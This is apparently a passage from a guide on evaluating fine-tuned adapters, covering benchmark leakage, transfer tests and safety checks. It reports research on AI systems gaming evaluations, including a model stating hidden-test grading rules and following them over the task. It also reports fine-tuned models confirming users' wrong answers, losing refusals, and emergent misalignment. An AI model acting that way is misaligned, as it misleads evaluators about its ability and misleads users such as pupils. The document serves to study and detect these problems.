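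The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Spiesberger and colleagues say that their control benchmarks are imperfect. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, which may be too hard to show an improvement, since Olmo 3 scores about 28% on it and random guessing scores about 24%. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions. MBPP and HumanEval are probably the best-matched pair, since both test Python programming. For that pair, the control score rose by 11.7 points after training on semantic duplicates.

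The similar-item baseline is also weak evidence that a shared topic does not explain the gains, because the team found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the data they searched. The closest matches to ZebraLogic were mostly much easier puzzles, and training on them lowered accuracy by 14 points. A stricter baseline for MuSR would use new mysteries from different logic trees, with reasoning by the same teacher. The teacher should stay the same because it affects accuracy, which in shorter runs on exact copies reached 87.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

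Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones reduced accuracy by more than 8 points. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on about half of that benchmark, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

### Matching the clean run

Removing duplicates also makes the training set smaller, which could itself change the score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) avoids this problem by training the clean model on as many examples as the contaminated one, with ordinary instruction data in place of the benchmark items.

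Spiesberger and colleagues used the same design to study more realistic levels of leakage. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples for ten passes. In a second version, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items, four for each item. In a third, they replaced those 500 examples with exact copies of the items. They list no LoRA settings for these runs, which probably used full fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 MuSR items.

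| Base model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The contaminated Qwen3-8B gained 17.7 points over its base model. But the clean run gained 7.8 points without any MuSR duplicates, so only 9.9 points can be attributed to the duplicates. A developer who had only the base model for comparison would have attributed all 17.7 points either to leakage, nearly doubling its actual effect, or to training, overlooking the leakage.

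The Olmo result shows why the contaminated and clean runs should both be allowed to choose from the same set of checkpoints. After five passes, the contaminated run had no lead over the clean run, which scored 57.4%. After ten passes, it led by 11.4 points, partly because the clean run had fallen to 51.0%. If each run keeps the better of its two checkpoints, the lead is 5.0 points.

The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so it took the rate of four duplicates per item in 10,000 examples from MBPP. It duplicated all 125 items at once, and the duplicates made up 5% of the training set, so "natural" describes each item's exposure better than it describes the whole mixture.

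### A contaminated adapter without a matched baseline

In *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues study leakage through an adapter directly. They used two recommendation datasets, one of film ratings and one of book ratings. For each, they trained a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on a 10% sample of the dataset, including some of its test data, together with six times as much data from six unrelated datasets. They then built seven recommendation systems on Vicuna with and without the adapter.

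AUC is the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen item the user liked above one the user did not. With contamination, it rose in 6 of the 14 comparisons, by 4% to 7% of its original value, and fell in the other 8, by 3% to 13%. BinLLM originally had the highest score on the book data, but contamination lowered its AUC from 0.821 to 0.746 and moved it to fifth place. Contamination can therefore change which system looks best.

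Most of the adapter's training data was unrelated to the target, and the clean version had no adapter. The differences therefore combine the effects of leaked items, unrelated data and extra training of any kind. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that leaked items from the target's own domain inflate scores and that unrelated data usually lower them. Measuring leakage alone would require a clean version with an adapter trained on the same mixture, but with other film or book ratings in place of the leaked sample.

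### When the base model has already seen the test

A developer can control the adapter's training data but usually not the base model's. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether early exposure to test items still matters after a long period of clean training. They continued pretraining four models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items, which the clean version left out.

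The contaminated models' scores jumped when they were trained on the test items and then fell back, leaving little or no gap between the two versions by the end. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained each version further on the benchmarks' own training sets, which contained no test items, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The gap reappeared in this stage, exceeding 2 points in every case except one and reaching about 4 points.

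Clean adapter data are not enough to rule out leakage. Suppose a contaminated and a clean base model both score 62%, and the same adapter training on clean data raises the contaminated model to 69% and the clean model to 66%. Three points of the contaminated model's seven-point gain come from test items in its original training data, but the developer could not detect this from its base score or the adapter's data.

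Training on worked solutions produced an extra gain only on the contaminated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning also produced a smaller gain on related ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning extracts something more general from the leaked items.

These effects are small compared with the uncertainty. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the 95% interval for a difference between two models with accuracy near 70% is about ±3.5 points by their method. Their intervals also leave out differences between training seeds. The consistency across models and tasks is more convincing than any single gap. Larger models may behave differently.

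A developer can limit the problem by looking for benchmark items that the base model can recite. Qin and colleagues give leaked items zero credit, which substantially lowers some models' scores and changes their ranking. Zero credit can overcorrect, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised. Suppose the base model recites 50 of the 500 problems, and the adapter solves 45 of those and 305 of the rest. Its score is 70% on the full benchmark, 61% with zero credit for the 50, and 67.8% if the developer drops them from the test. Dropping them treats all the candidates alike, but the check can miss leaked items, because a model may have memorised an answer without being able to recite the question.

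### Training on the test deliberately

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) show how much leakage alone can raise a score. They trained six small models on the test data of HELM-lite, a collection of ten public tests. In one experiment, they trained on nine of the tests and held out OpenBookQA, a science test. The smallest model, with 23 million parameters, scored 82.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the public leaderboard in May 2025. It also scored 98.6% on GSM8K, but it scored 0% on OpenBookQA. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model did not answer in the expected form.

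Training on the test data itself gives a worst-case baseline. Hasan and colleagues trained some models for up to 100 passes over the test data, raising the number of passes until the models clearly overfitted. A developer could do the same with an adapter of the rank they plan to use, to see whether its size limits memorisation at all. The resulting score would be an upper limit on how much exact copies of test items could contribute, but it would not show whether the real candidate was trained on any.

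Deliberately training a model on test items can also help to detect leakage. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a stand-in model on some items of a programming benchmark and compare its answers on those items with its answers on the rest. They record whether the code passes its tests, how closely it resembles the reference solution and what probability the model assigned to it. They then train a classifier on these examples to recognise items that a model has trained on, and apply it to another model whose training data are unknown. The classifier identified over 65% of 108 problems known to be in the training data of the programming model StarCoder-7B.

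Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that StarCoder's success rate was 4.9 times as high on those 108 problems as on the others. Memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates, and a model would do better on easy problems anyway. Comparing two versions of the same model avoids this problem, because both answer the same items.

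### Random rewards

A developer who uses reinforcement learning can repeat the training with rewards assigned at random. The model still trains on the same problems, but the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. If the score rises almost as much as before, most of the original gain did not depend on rewarding right answers.

The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a later review, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On these figures, information about right answers accounts for only 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse under random rewards.

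Leakage is one possible explanation, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for it. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation sets are very similar.

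One explanation is that the training method clips each update, which limits how far the update can change the probability of an answer, and that this clipping reinforces habits that already help the model, such as reasoning in code. A rival explanation is that the gains depend on how strong the model is at the start, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

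*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers evidence that random rewards can have large effects even when the training input contains no leaked problems. It describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions produced sharply different results, although neither contained a real problem. The paper suggests that a prompt can trigger a useful behaviour the model already has, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

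A large gain under random rewards is a good reason not to credit the reward for the improvement, but it does not establish leakage. The developer should also repeat the random run with several seeds, because random updates can raise or lower the score by chance.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Base models differ in how much benchmark-like material they have already seen, which makes it hard to choose one to adapt. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose training every model on the benchmark's own training set before testing it. They applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model for five passes at each of three learning rates, using parameter-efficient methods (a family that includes LoRA), and used a separate validation set to choose which checkpoint to keep.

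They compared the rankings from different benchmarks using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average agreement between pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

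Greater agreement suggests that unequal preparation caused much of the earlier conflict. But the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and some of the agreement is probably because bigger models learn more from the same training. The 20 checkpoints in the running example share a base model, so the extra training might bring their scores closer together without showing which is best.

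The procedure would also change the adapters. It measures what a model can achieve after further training, whereas the developer wants to deploy a checkpoint as it is. If one checkpoint formats its answers properly and another does not, that difference matters to pupils, and giving both the same training would remove it. The procedure also does not erase memorised test items, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that training on a benchmark's own training set may make them easier for the model to recall. It is therefore most useful earlier, when the developer is choosing which base model to adapt.

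### Interpreting the 4-point difference

In the running example, the chosen adapter scores 70%, the adapter trained without the duplicates scores 66%, and the base model scores 62%. Judging by these scores alone, the duplicates account for half of the 8-point gain.

Before accepting this, the developer should check how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.3 points, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A four-point difference is then about 2.2 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Averaging three runs of each recipe reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.1 points.

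The two adapters must also have been selected in the same way. The 70% is the best of 20 scores, so if the 66% comes from a single checkpoint, luck in selection could explain up to about 1.7 points of the difference. The developer should therefore repeat all four runs without the duplicates and choose from the 20 new checkpoints in the same way. The developer should also replace the removed problems with others of similar topic and difficulty, or the difference will include the effect of training on less mathematics.

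Repeating all four runs without the duplicates may also change which one is chosen. Suppose the winning run's training data contained most of the duplicates and its score falls from 70% to 66%, while another run's data contained few and its score falls only from 69% to 68%. The second run's recipe is then better on this benchmark.

If the difference remains after these checks, the developer can say that the duplicates raised this benchmark score by about 4 points. The other 4 points, from 62% to 66%, could come from formatting, from duplicates that the filter missed or from test items that the base model saw during pretraining, rather than from better mathematics. Both adapters start from the same base model, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out any leakage that affects them equally.

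The 4 points from the duplicates may also reflect useful learning. An adapter that learned a method from a reworded benchmark problem about percentages may be more helpful to a pupil. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, semantic duplicates of MBPP also improved performance on another programming benchmark. The 70% adapter could therefore be better than, as good as or worse than the 66% adapter at helping pupils, and their scores on these 500 problems are not enough to tell which.

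## Testing whether the gain carries over to other tasks

The developer can use a transfer check to test whether an adapter's gain extends beyond the 500 benchmark problems. The check scores the unchanged adapter on items or tasks that were not used in training or selection and that differ from the benchmark in a stated way.

### Five distances from the benchmark

| Test | In the running example | What it rules out if the gain survives | What it leaves open |
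|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen items of the same benchmark | 500 more problems from the same source | Luck on the selection items, and training on those items | Anything that works on every item, such as formatting |
| Reworded or altered items | The same problems with new wording, numbers or conditions | Recall of exact wording or, if the answers change, of stored answers | Methods that suit only these kinds of problem |
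| Newly written items of the same kind | Problems that a teacher writes for the same syllabus | Leakage of the original items, including into the base model | Habits that suit this layout and answer format |
| A related benchmark | Another school mathematics test with a different layout | A gain limited to one benchmark's style | Weaknesses that both tests share, such as marking only the final answer |
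| A different task needing the same ability | Finding the mistake in a pupil's working | A gain limited to producing final answers | Whether pupils learn more |

Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer that rewording may miss. If the developer replaces apples with pears but keeps the numbers, an adapter that has memorised the answer 24 may still recognise the problem and give 24. If the developer changes the numbers so that the answer is 36, the memorised answer becomes wrong.

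A gain that carries over to a very different task is strong evidence of a broader improvement, but one that disappears is harder to interpret, because the task may also be more difficult or need other knowledge. It therefore helps to test tasks similar to the benchmark first, then less similar ones. Suppose the adapter gains 8 points on unseen items, 7 on altered ones and 2 on a related benchmark. Memory of particular items is then unlikely to explain the gain, and the developer should look at what the benchmark's problems have in common.

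Two benchmarks with similar descriptions can require different work, so judging how similar they are takes care. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares coding benchmarks by the kinds of code change their tasks require. It cites Shibaev and colleagues' finding that optimising for one coding benchmark brought limited improvement on other evaluations, but notes that a difference in the required changes does not establish why a gain failed to transfer.

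### Altered coding tasks

In October 2026, Lo and Lo published MaxxBench, a large test with altered items. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues report that such small changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

In November, Qin and colleagues reproduced the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pass rate fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% of attempts on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. Copied solutions are a less likely cause than usual, because DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch and, as Epoch AI notes, never contributed them to the open-source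 projects they concern.

The altered tasks may also simply be harder, since an extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. To separate the two explanations, we would need to see how far the score falls for a model that nobody had optimised for DeepSWE. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, but with 89 tasks the standard error of each altered score is between about 3.5 and 5 points, so that change could be chance. Both are released models, not adapters on a known base, so their falls can't be compared with that of an earlier version of the same model.

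Altering a task can reveal more if the change contradicts something the model may have memorised. Qin and colleagues describe a study by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. In 23% of its attempts, K3.1 stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the old rule. Extra difficulty could explain a lower score on an altered task, but it would not make a model follow a rule that the task contradicts.

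### Calculating the transfer ratio

The base model gives a developer testing an adapter the control that MaxxBench lacks. In the running example, the base model scores 62% on the benchmark and the adapter 70%. On a related benchmark, they score 55% and 57%. The adapter scores 13 points lower on the related benchmark, but the base model also scores 7 points lower, so the adapter's gain shrinks by only 6 points, from 8 to 2.

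The transfer ratio is the gain on the transfer test divided by the gain on the benchmark:

R = 2/8 = 0.25

To find its uncertainty, the developer needs the standard error of each gain. Suppose both tests have 500 problems. On the benchmark, the adapter is right on 70 problems that the base model gets wrong, and wrong on 30 that the base model gets right. On the related test, those numbers are 45 and 35. If the two models disagree on m of n problems and the adapter's net gain is g problems, the standard error of the gain is

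√(m − g²/n) / n

This gives 1.97 points for the benchmark and 1.79 for the related test. A ratio R is then compatible with the results, at the 95% level, if 2 − 8R is no further from zero than

1.96 × √(1.79² + R² × 1.97²)

The data are compatible with ratios from −0.20 to 0.85, so the gain might not transfer at all, or most of it might. With 5,000 related problems and the same rates of disagreement, the interval narrows to between 0.10 and 0.55, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the benchmark gain.

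The ratio of 0.25 is probably too low, because the adapter had the highest of 20 scores and some of its 8-point gain may be luck. If 1.7 points of it are luck, the ratio is 2/6.3, or 0.32. Measuring the benchmark gain on unseen items from the same source removes this bias. The interval describes one finished adapter, so a developer who wants to know whether the training recipe transfers also needs to train adapters with several seeds.

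### New tasks after optimisation

The transfer ratio becomes almost meaningless when the benchmark gain is small. For example, in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimised the prompts and control code around GPT-5.5 on 12 hard Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, then tested the resulting agents on those tasks plus 10 new ones. GPT-5.5's weights never changed, so the experiment tested no adapters, but each optimiser used scores to decide what to keep.

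Wang and colleagues compared three optimisers. GEPA changed only the prompt, and Meta Harness changed the agent's code. RELAI-VCL could change either, and rejected any edit that broke a task the agent could already solve. Each optimiser had 200 attempts at tasks to learn from. The researchers then ran every agent twice on each task. They report percentages for the original 12 tasks and for all 22. Converting these to counts and subtracting gives the results for the 10 new tasks.

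| Agent | Passes on the 12 original tasks | Passes on the 10 new tasks | Gain on original, in points | Gain on new, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | – | – |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | +8 | −15 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | +4 | +20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | +17 | +15 |

The transfer ratios are −1.8 for GEPA, 4.8 for Meta Harness and 0.9 for RELAI-VCL. The Meta Harness ratio depends on a single extra pass on the original tasks and would have been undefined if that attempt had failed. With counts this small, the two gains are more informative than their ratio.

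Across all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent scored 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the unoptimised agent, a difference of one pass in 44. The prompt is better evidence that GEPA overfitted. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and the additions were mostly lessons named after individual tasks. Meta Harness instead improved how the agent detects that a command has finished and how it handles malformed tool calls, both of which could help on any task.

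Wang and colleagues conclude that gains carried over and continued to grow only when the optimiser rejected edits that broke earlier successes. They work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL. Meta Harness had no such rule, yet its agent passed one more attempt on the new tasks than RELAI-VCL's. After a second round of optimisation, on all 22 tasks, RELAI-VCL's agent rose from 32 passes to 34, GEPA's rose from 24 to 32 and Meta Harness's fell from 30 to 26. The second-round scores don't measure transfer, because every optimiser had used the new tasks by then.

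Faults in a benchmark can also produce gains that don't transfer. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests and the instructions did not match. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions did not mention. An optimiser that learns this unwritten rule from failed attempts will raise the score on that task without making the agent better at anything else.

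IFBench (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new constraints within a familiar task, following instructions. A program can check each constraint, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues cite its finding that models trained on a small set of such constraints overfitted to them and did poorly on unseen ones. The finding is not specific to LoRA. A similar check in the running example would be to train the adapter on problems without ratios and then test it on ratios.

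### Harder tests, floors and ceilings

A small gain on a transfer test may mean that the test is very hard or very easy, rather than that the adapter has learned something narrow. The 8-point gain on the benchmark multiplies the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by 1.43. The same multiplier would raise a base score of 5% to 7% on a very hard test, and 93% to 95% on a very easy one. Both gains are 2 points and give a transfer ratio of 0.25, although the adapter has the same effect on the odds in all three tests.

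In the running example, the score on the related benchmark rises from 55% to 57%. Neither score is close to an extreme, and the rise multiplies the odds by only 1.08, so a floor or ceiling can't explain the low ratio.

A developer can find out how much a transfer test's difficulty matters by training another model directly for that test. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate an unstated rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers' programs generate many puzzles from each rule, varying the colours, positions and sizes. They trained models on either small grids (at most 15 squares on a side) or larger ones, then tested them on both sizes. The two training sets used the same 123 rules, and the tests covered 118 of them,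 with 20 new puzzles each. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | Small training grids, small test | Small training grids, large test | Large training grids, large test | Large training grids, small test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

After training on small grids, Qwen3 scored 44.2 points lower on large grids than on small ones. When trained on large grids, it scored 65% on them, so their difficulty explains little of that drop. T5Gemma dropped further, by 58.5 points, but it scored only 33.9% on large grids even when trained on them, so about half of its drop could come from difficulty.

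One result in the last column makes transfer look better than it was. After training on large grids, T5Gemma scored 11 points higher on small grids than on large ones because the small grids were easier for it. Training on small grids would have given it 64.4% on them.

The developer in the running example could use the same control by training a reference adapter on the related benchmark's own training set. If the reference adapter gains 10 points, the original adapter's 2-point gain is a small part of what this kind of training can achieve. If the reference adapter gains only 3 points, the original adapter has achieved most of the possible gain.

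The prompt can also hide a gain that does carry over. In another comparison by Nishat and colleagues, T5Gemma solved 43.6% of puzzles and Qwen3 solved 36.7% when the prompt included one example pair. With four pairs, T5Gemma solved 23.4% and Qwen3 solved 51.9%, possibly because T5Gemma handles long inputs less well. A transfer test with longer prompts than the benchmark could make an adapter look narrow for a similar reason.

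### Comparing checkpoint rankings

The transfer ratio describes only the winning checkpoint. To check whether the benchmark puts the whole pool in the right order, the developer needs scores for all 20 checkpoints on both tests. Kendall's τ, used earlier to compare rankings of models, can measure how well the two rankings agree. It averages 0 if they are unrelated.

Noise lowers τ even when two tests measure exactly the same thing, so the developer needs something to compare it with. One method takes three steps:

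1. Split the benchmark into random halves of 250 problems, rank the checkpoints on each half, and compute τ between the two rankings.
2. Compute τ between one of those halves and 250 problems from the related test.
3. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

For the earlier pool with benchmark-specific differences, the first figure should be about 0.46. The second should be about 0.13 if the related test has benchmark-specific differences of the same size but shares only the intended behaviour with the benchmark. The gap between them indicates how much of the ranking depends on the choice of benchmark.

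Twenty checkpoints are too few for a precise answer. For unrelated rankings, τ has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true value of 0.13 is hard to distinguish from zero. Repeating the splits doesn't help, since it adds no checkpoints. If checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, 20 checkpoints from four runs provide less information than 20 from separate runs. Rankings are more useful when candidates differ widely, as in Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt's comparison of 61 models.

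Nishat and colleagues report a case in which the checkpoint that scored best on familiar tasks did not score best on another benchmark. They saved checkpoints after different numbers of passes through the training data and tested them on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, whose rules were mostly new to the models. T5Gemma did best on new puzzles with familiar rules after 30 passes, but its best ARC-AGI scores came after 15 and 20 passes.

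These ARC-AGI scores are all close to zero. They vary in steps of 0.25%, which corresponds to 400 puzzles, so T5Gemma solved 8 after 15 or 20 passes and 5 after 30. The count varied across its eight trained checkpoints about as much as chance would produce if all eight were equally good. Nishat and colleagues caution that they identified the peaks only after seeing the scores.

The other two models don't clearly support the pattern. Qwen1.5-MoE did best on familiar rules after 5 passes, and its ARC-AGI score at that point tied for its best. Qwen3 solved between 1 and 14 ARC-AGI puzzles, a wider range than chance would likely produce, and peaked after 25 passes. Its best LoRA run on familiar rules also lasted 25 passes, while its best full fine-tuning run lasted 20. The paper does not specify which method produced the ARC-AGI scores. If it was LoRA, the same checkpoint did best on both tests.

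Of the four experiments in this section, only this one is known to include LoRA adapters, and it provides little evidence that the benchmark would pick the wrong adapter. Its grid-size results are much stronger evidence that high scores can depend on narrow features of the training data.

### False comfort

A high transfer ratio can mislead if the transfer test shares the benchmark's weaknesses. Suppose both tests accept an answer only on the last line. An adapter that has learned only to put the answer there could gain 8 points on each, for a transfer ratio of 1, without getting better at mathematics. The checkpoint rankings from the two tests would also agree closely.

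If two tests accept any correct final number, neither can detect invalid working behind a correct answer. A teacher can check for this by grading the working of 100 answers from the base model and 100 from the adapter on the same problems. A sample this small could still miss a modest difference in how often the working is valid.

Leakage can affect the transfer test as well as the benchmark. Public mathematics tests often draw on the same competitions and textbooks, so the developer should search the training data for duplicates of problems from both. The best way to keep test problems out of the base model's training data is to write them after that data was collected. New problems can still closely resemble old ones, like the semantic duplicates Spiesberger and colleagues found, so they need checking too.

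If the developer names a public benchmark as the transfer test in advance, a contractor can also collect training problems that resemble both that benchmark and the one used for selection. In Gallego's experiments, four programs passed the held-out check because the task descriptions had accidentally revealed how it was configured. To reduce this risk, the developer can state in advance what kind of transfer the adapter must show but keep the test items private until training and selection are over.

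### Does a narrow adapter need to transfer?

Many adapters are built for a single task, and it seems unfair to mark them down for not being good at others. There is no reason to expect the email-routing adapter described earlier to improve at summarising emails. By this argument, a transfer ratio of 0.25 shows only that the developer picked an irrelevant second test.

The objection is right about irrelevant tests, but even a narrow claim needs some transfer. The email adapter has to work on next month's emails, which are unseen items of the same kind. How far the test should differ from the benchmark depends on the claim. If the developer of the mathematics adapter claims only that it solves problems like the benchmark's, unseen and altered items are enough. A claim that it helps with school mathematics needs a test with other layouts and other parts of the syllabus, and a claim that it has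 improved the model's reasoning needs tasks outside mathematics.

This can affect which adapter is better. Suppose a second adapter gains 5 points on the benchmark and 4 on the related test, compared with 8 and 2 for the first. If a share w of pupils' questions resembles the benchmark and the rest resemble the related test, the expected gains are

first adapter: 8w + 2(1 − w)

second adapter: 5w + 4(1 − w)

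The two adapters perform equally well when w, the share of questions that resemble the benchmark, is 0.4. Below that share, the second adapter is better, even though its benchmark score is 3 points lower.

The developer could estimate w by reading a sample of pupils' questions, or skip the formula and test both adapters on those questions. With 200 questions and disagreement on 16% of them, as on the related test, the standard error of a gain would be about 2.8 points. That is small enough to detect a gain of 8 points over the base model, but too large to detect a gain of 2 or to choose between these two adapters.

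## Checking behaviour that the benchmark does not measure

An adapter can improve a model's score on every mathematics test and still make the model worse at something those tests don't cover. Suppose the developer in the running example gives the same 200 harmful requests to the base model and the chosen adapter. The base model refuses 194 (97%) and the adapter refuses 182 (91%), while the benchmark score rises from 62% to 70%. The adapter therefore fails to refuse three times as often as the base model.

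If the adapter answers 14 requests that the base model refused, and refuses 2 that the base model answered, the standard error is 2.0 points by the formula used earlier for transfer gains. The true fall in the refusal rate is probably between 2 and 10 points.

### Why the top score gives no warning

Because the benchmark contains no harmful requests, its scores do not show the fall in refusals. Training and selection contribute to the fall separately. Training changes the whole pool, and we can suppose that the average checkpoint refuses 92% of harmful requests. Picking the top benchmark score then changes the expected refusal rate by

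κ × ρ × s

where κ is 1.87 for 20 checkpoints, ρ is the correlation between benchmark score and refusal rate in the pool, and s is the standard deviation of the refusal rates. If ρ is −0.3 and s is 2 points, the change is −1.1 points, which brings the winner to about 91%. Five of the six lost points come from training, so the developer would lose them even by picking a checkpoint at random.

If ρ is zero, selection doesn't lower the refusal rate on average, but it doesn't screen out adapters with low refusal rates either. The winner's refusal rate is a random draw from the pool and could easily be anywhere from 88% to 96%.

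### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) cite that paper in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* as evidence that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Newer experiments with LoRA have produced conflicting results on how often this happens.

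*RefusalGuard* (2026), the closest case to the running example, reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after LoRA training on harmless data. When 5% of the training data were harmful questions with answers, LoRA-trained models refused only 4% to 6% of the time.

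Vishnubhotla and colleagues tracked both accuracy and safety during training. They trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including GSM8K, with four LoRA settings each. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 1,840 harmful questions and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to flag harmful responses. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass. Harmful responses generally became more common over the first two passes and then rarer. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen-4B was safer, and Llama-1B was less safe.

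In these runs, choosing by accuracy would usually have selected the last checkpoint, after safety had recovered. A cautious developer who kept an early checkpoint because it had had less time to move away from the base model would often have kept one of the less safe ones. Other runs may not follow this pattern. *RefusalGuard* and Vishnubhotla and colleagues both trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with LoRA, yet they reached different conclusions about its safety. A developer therefore can't rely on published results for the same base model and has to test the adapter.

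Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that conclusions changed with the set of harmful questions and with the program that judged the responses. Some of their adapters had learned to answer multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions with a single letter or word, and answered harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard flagged many of these responses as unsafe, although they neither refused nor helped. The developer should therefore count such responses separately and read a sample of them.

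### Agreement with wrong answers

Besides refusals, a benchmark may not measure whether a model confirms users' wrong answers. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at these problems and at related ones about remainders, but it also began to confirm wrong answers. It did the same for other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, for questions about capital cities and medical advice.

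Azarbal and colleagues counted the model as confirming a mistake only if it gave the correct answer when asked directly, so ignorance can't explain the result. None of the training examples showed the model agreeing with a mistake.

This would be a serious fault in an adapter for pupils. A pupil who asks whether the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 4 needs to hear that it is 6. None of the 500 benchmark problems contains a pupil's wrong answer, so an adapter with this fault could still get the top score. The developer can test for the fault by adding a plausible wrong answer to problems that the adapter already solves.

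### Broad changes from narrow data

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this effect during LoRA training. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A language model judged the answers, and Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

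The rate of misaligned answers jumped early in the training on risky advice and fell after only 40 examples of safe advice. More risky advice then failed to raise it again, but this apparent resistance depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further risky training did bring the misaligned answers back.

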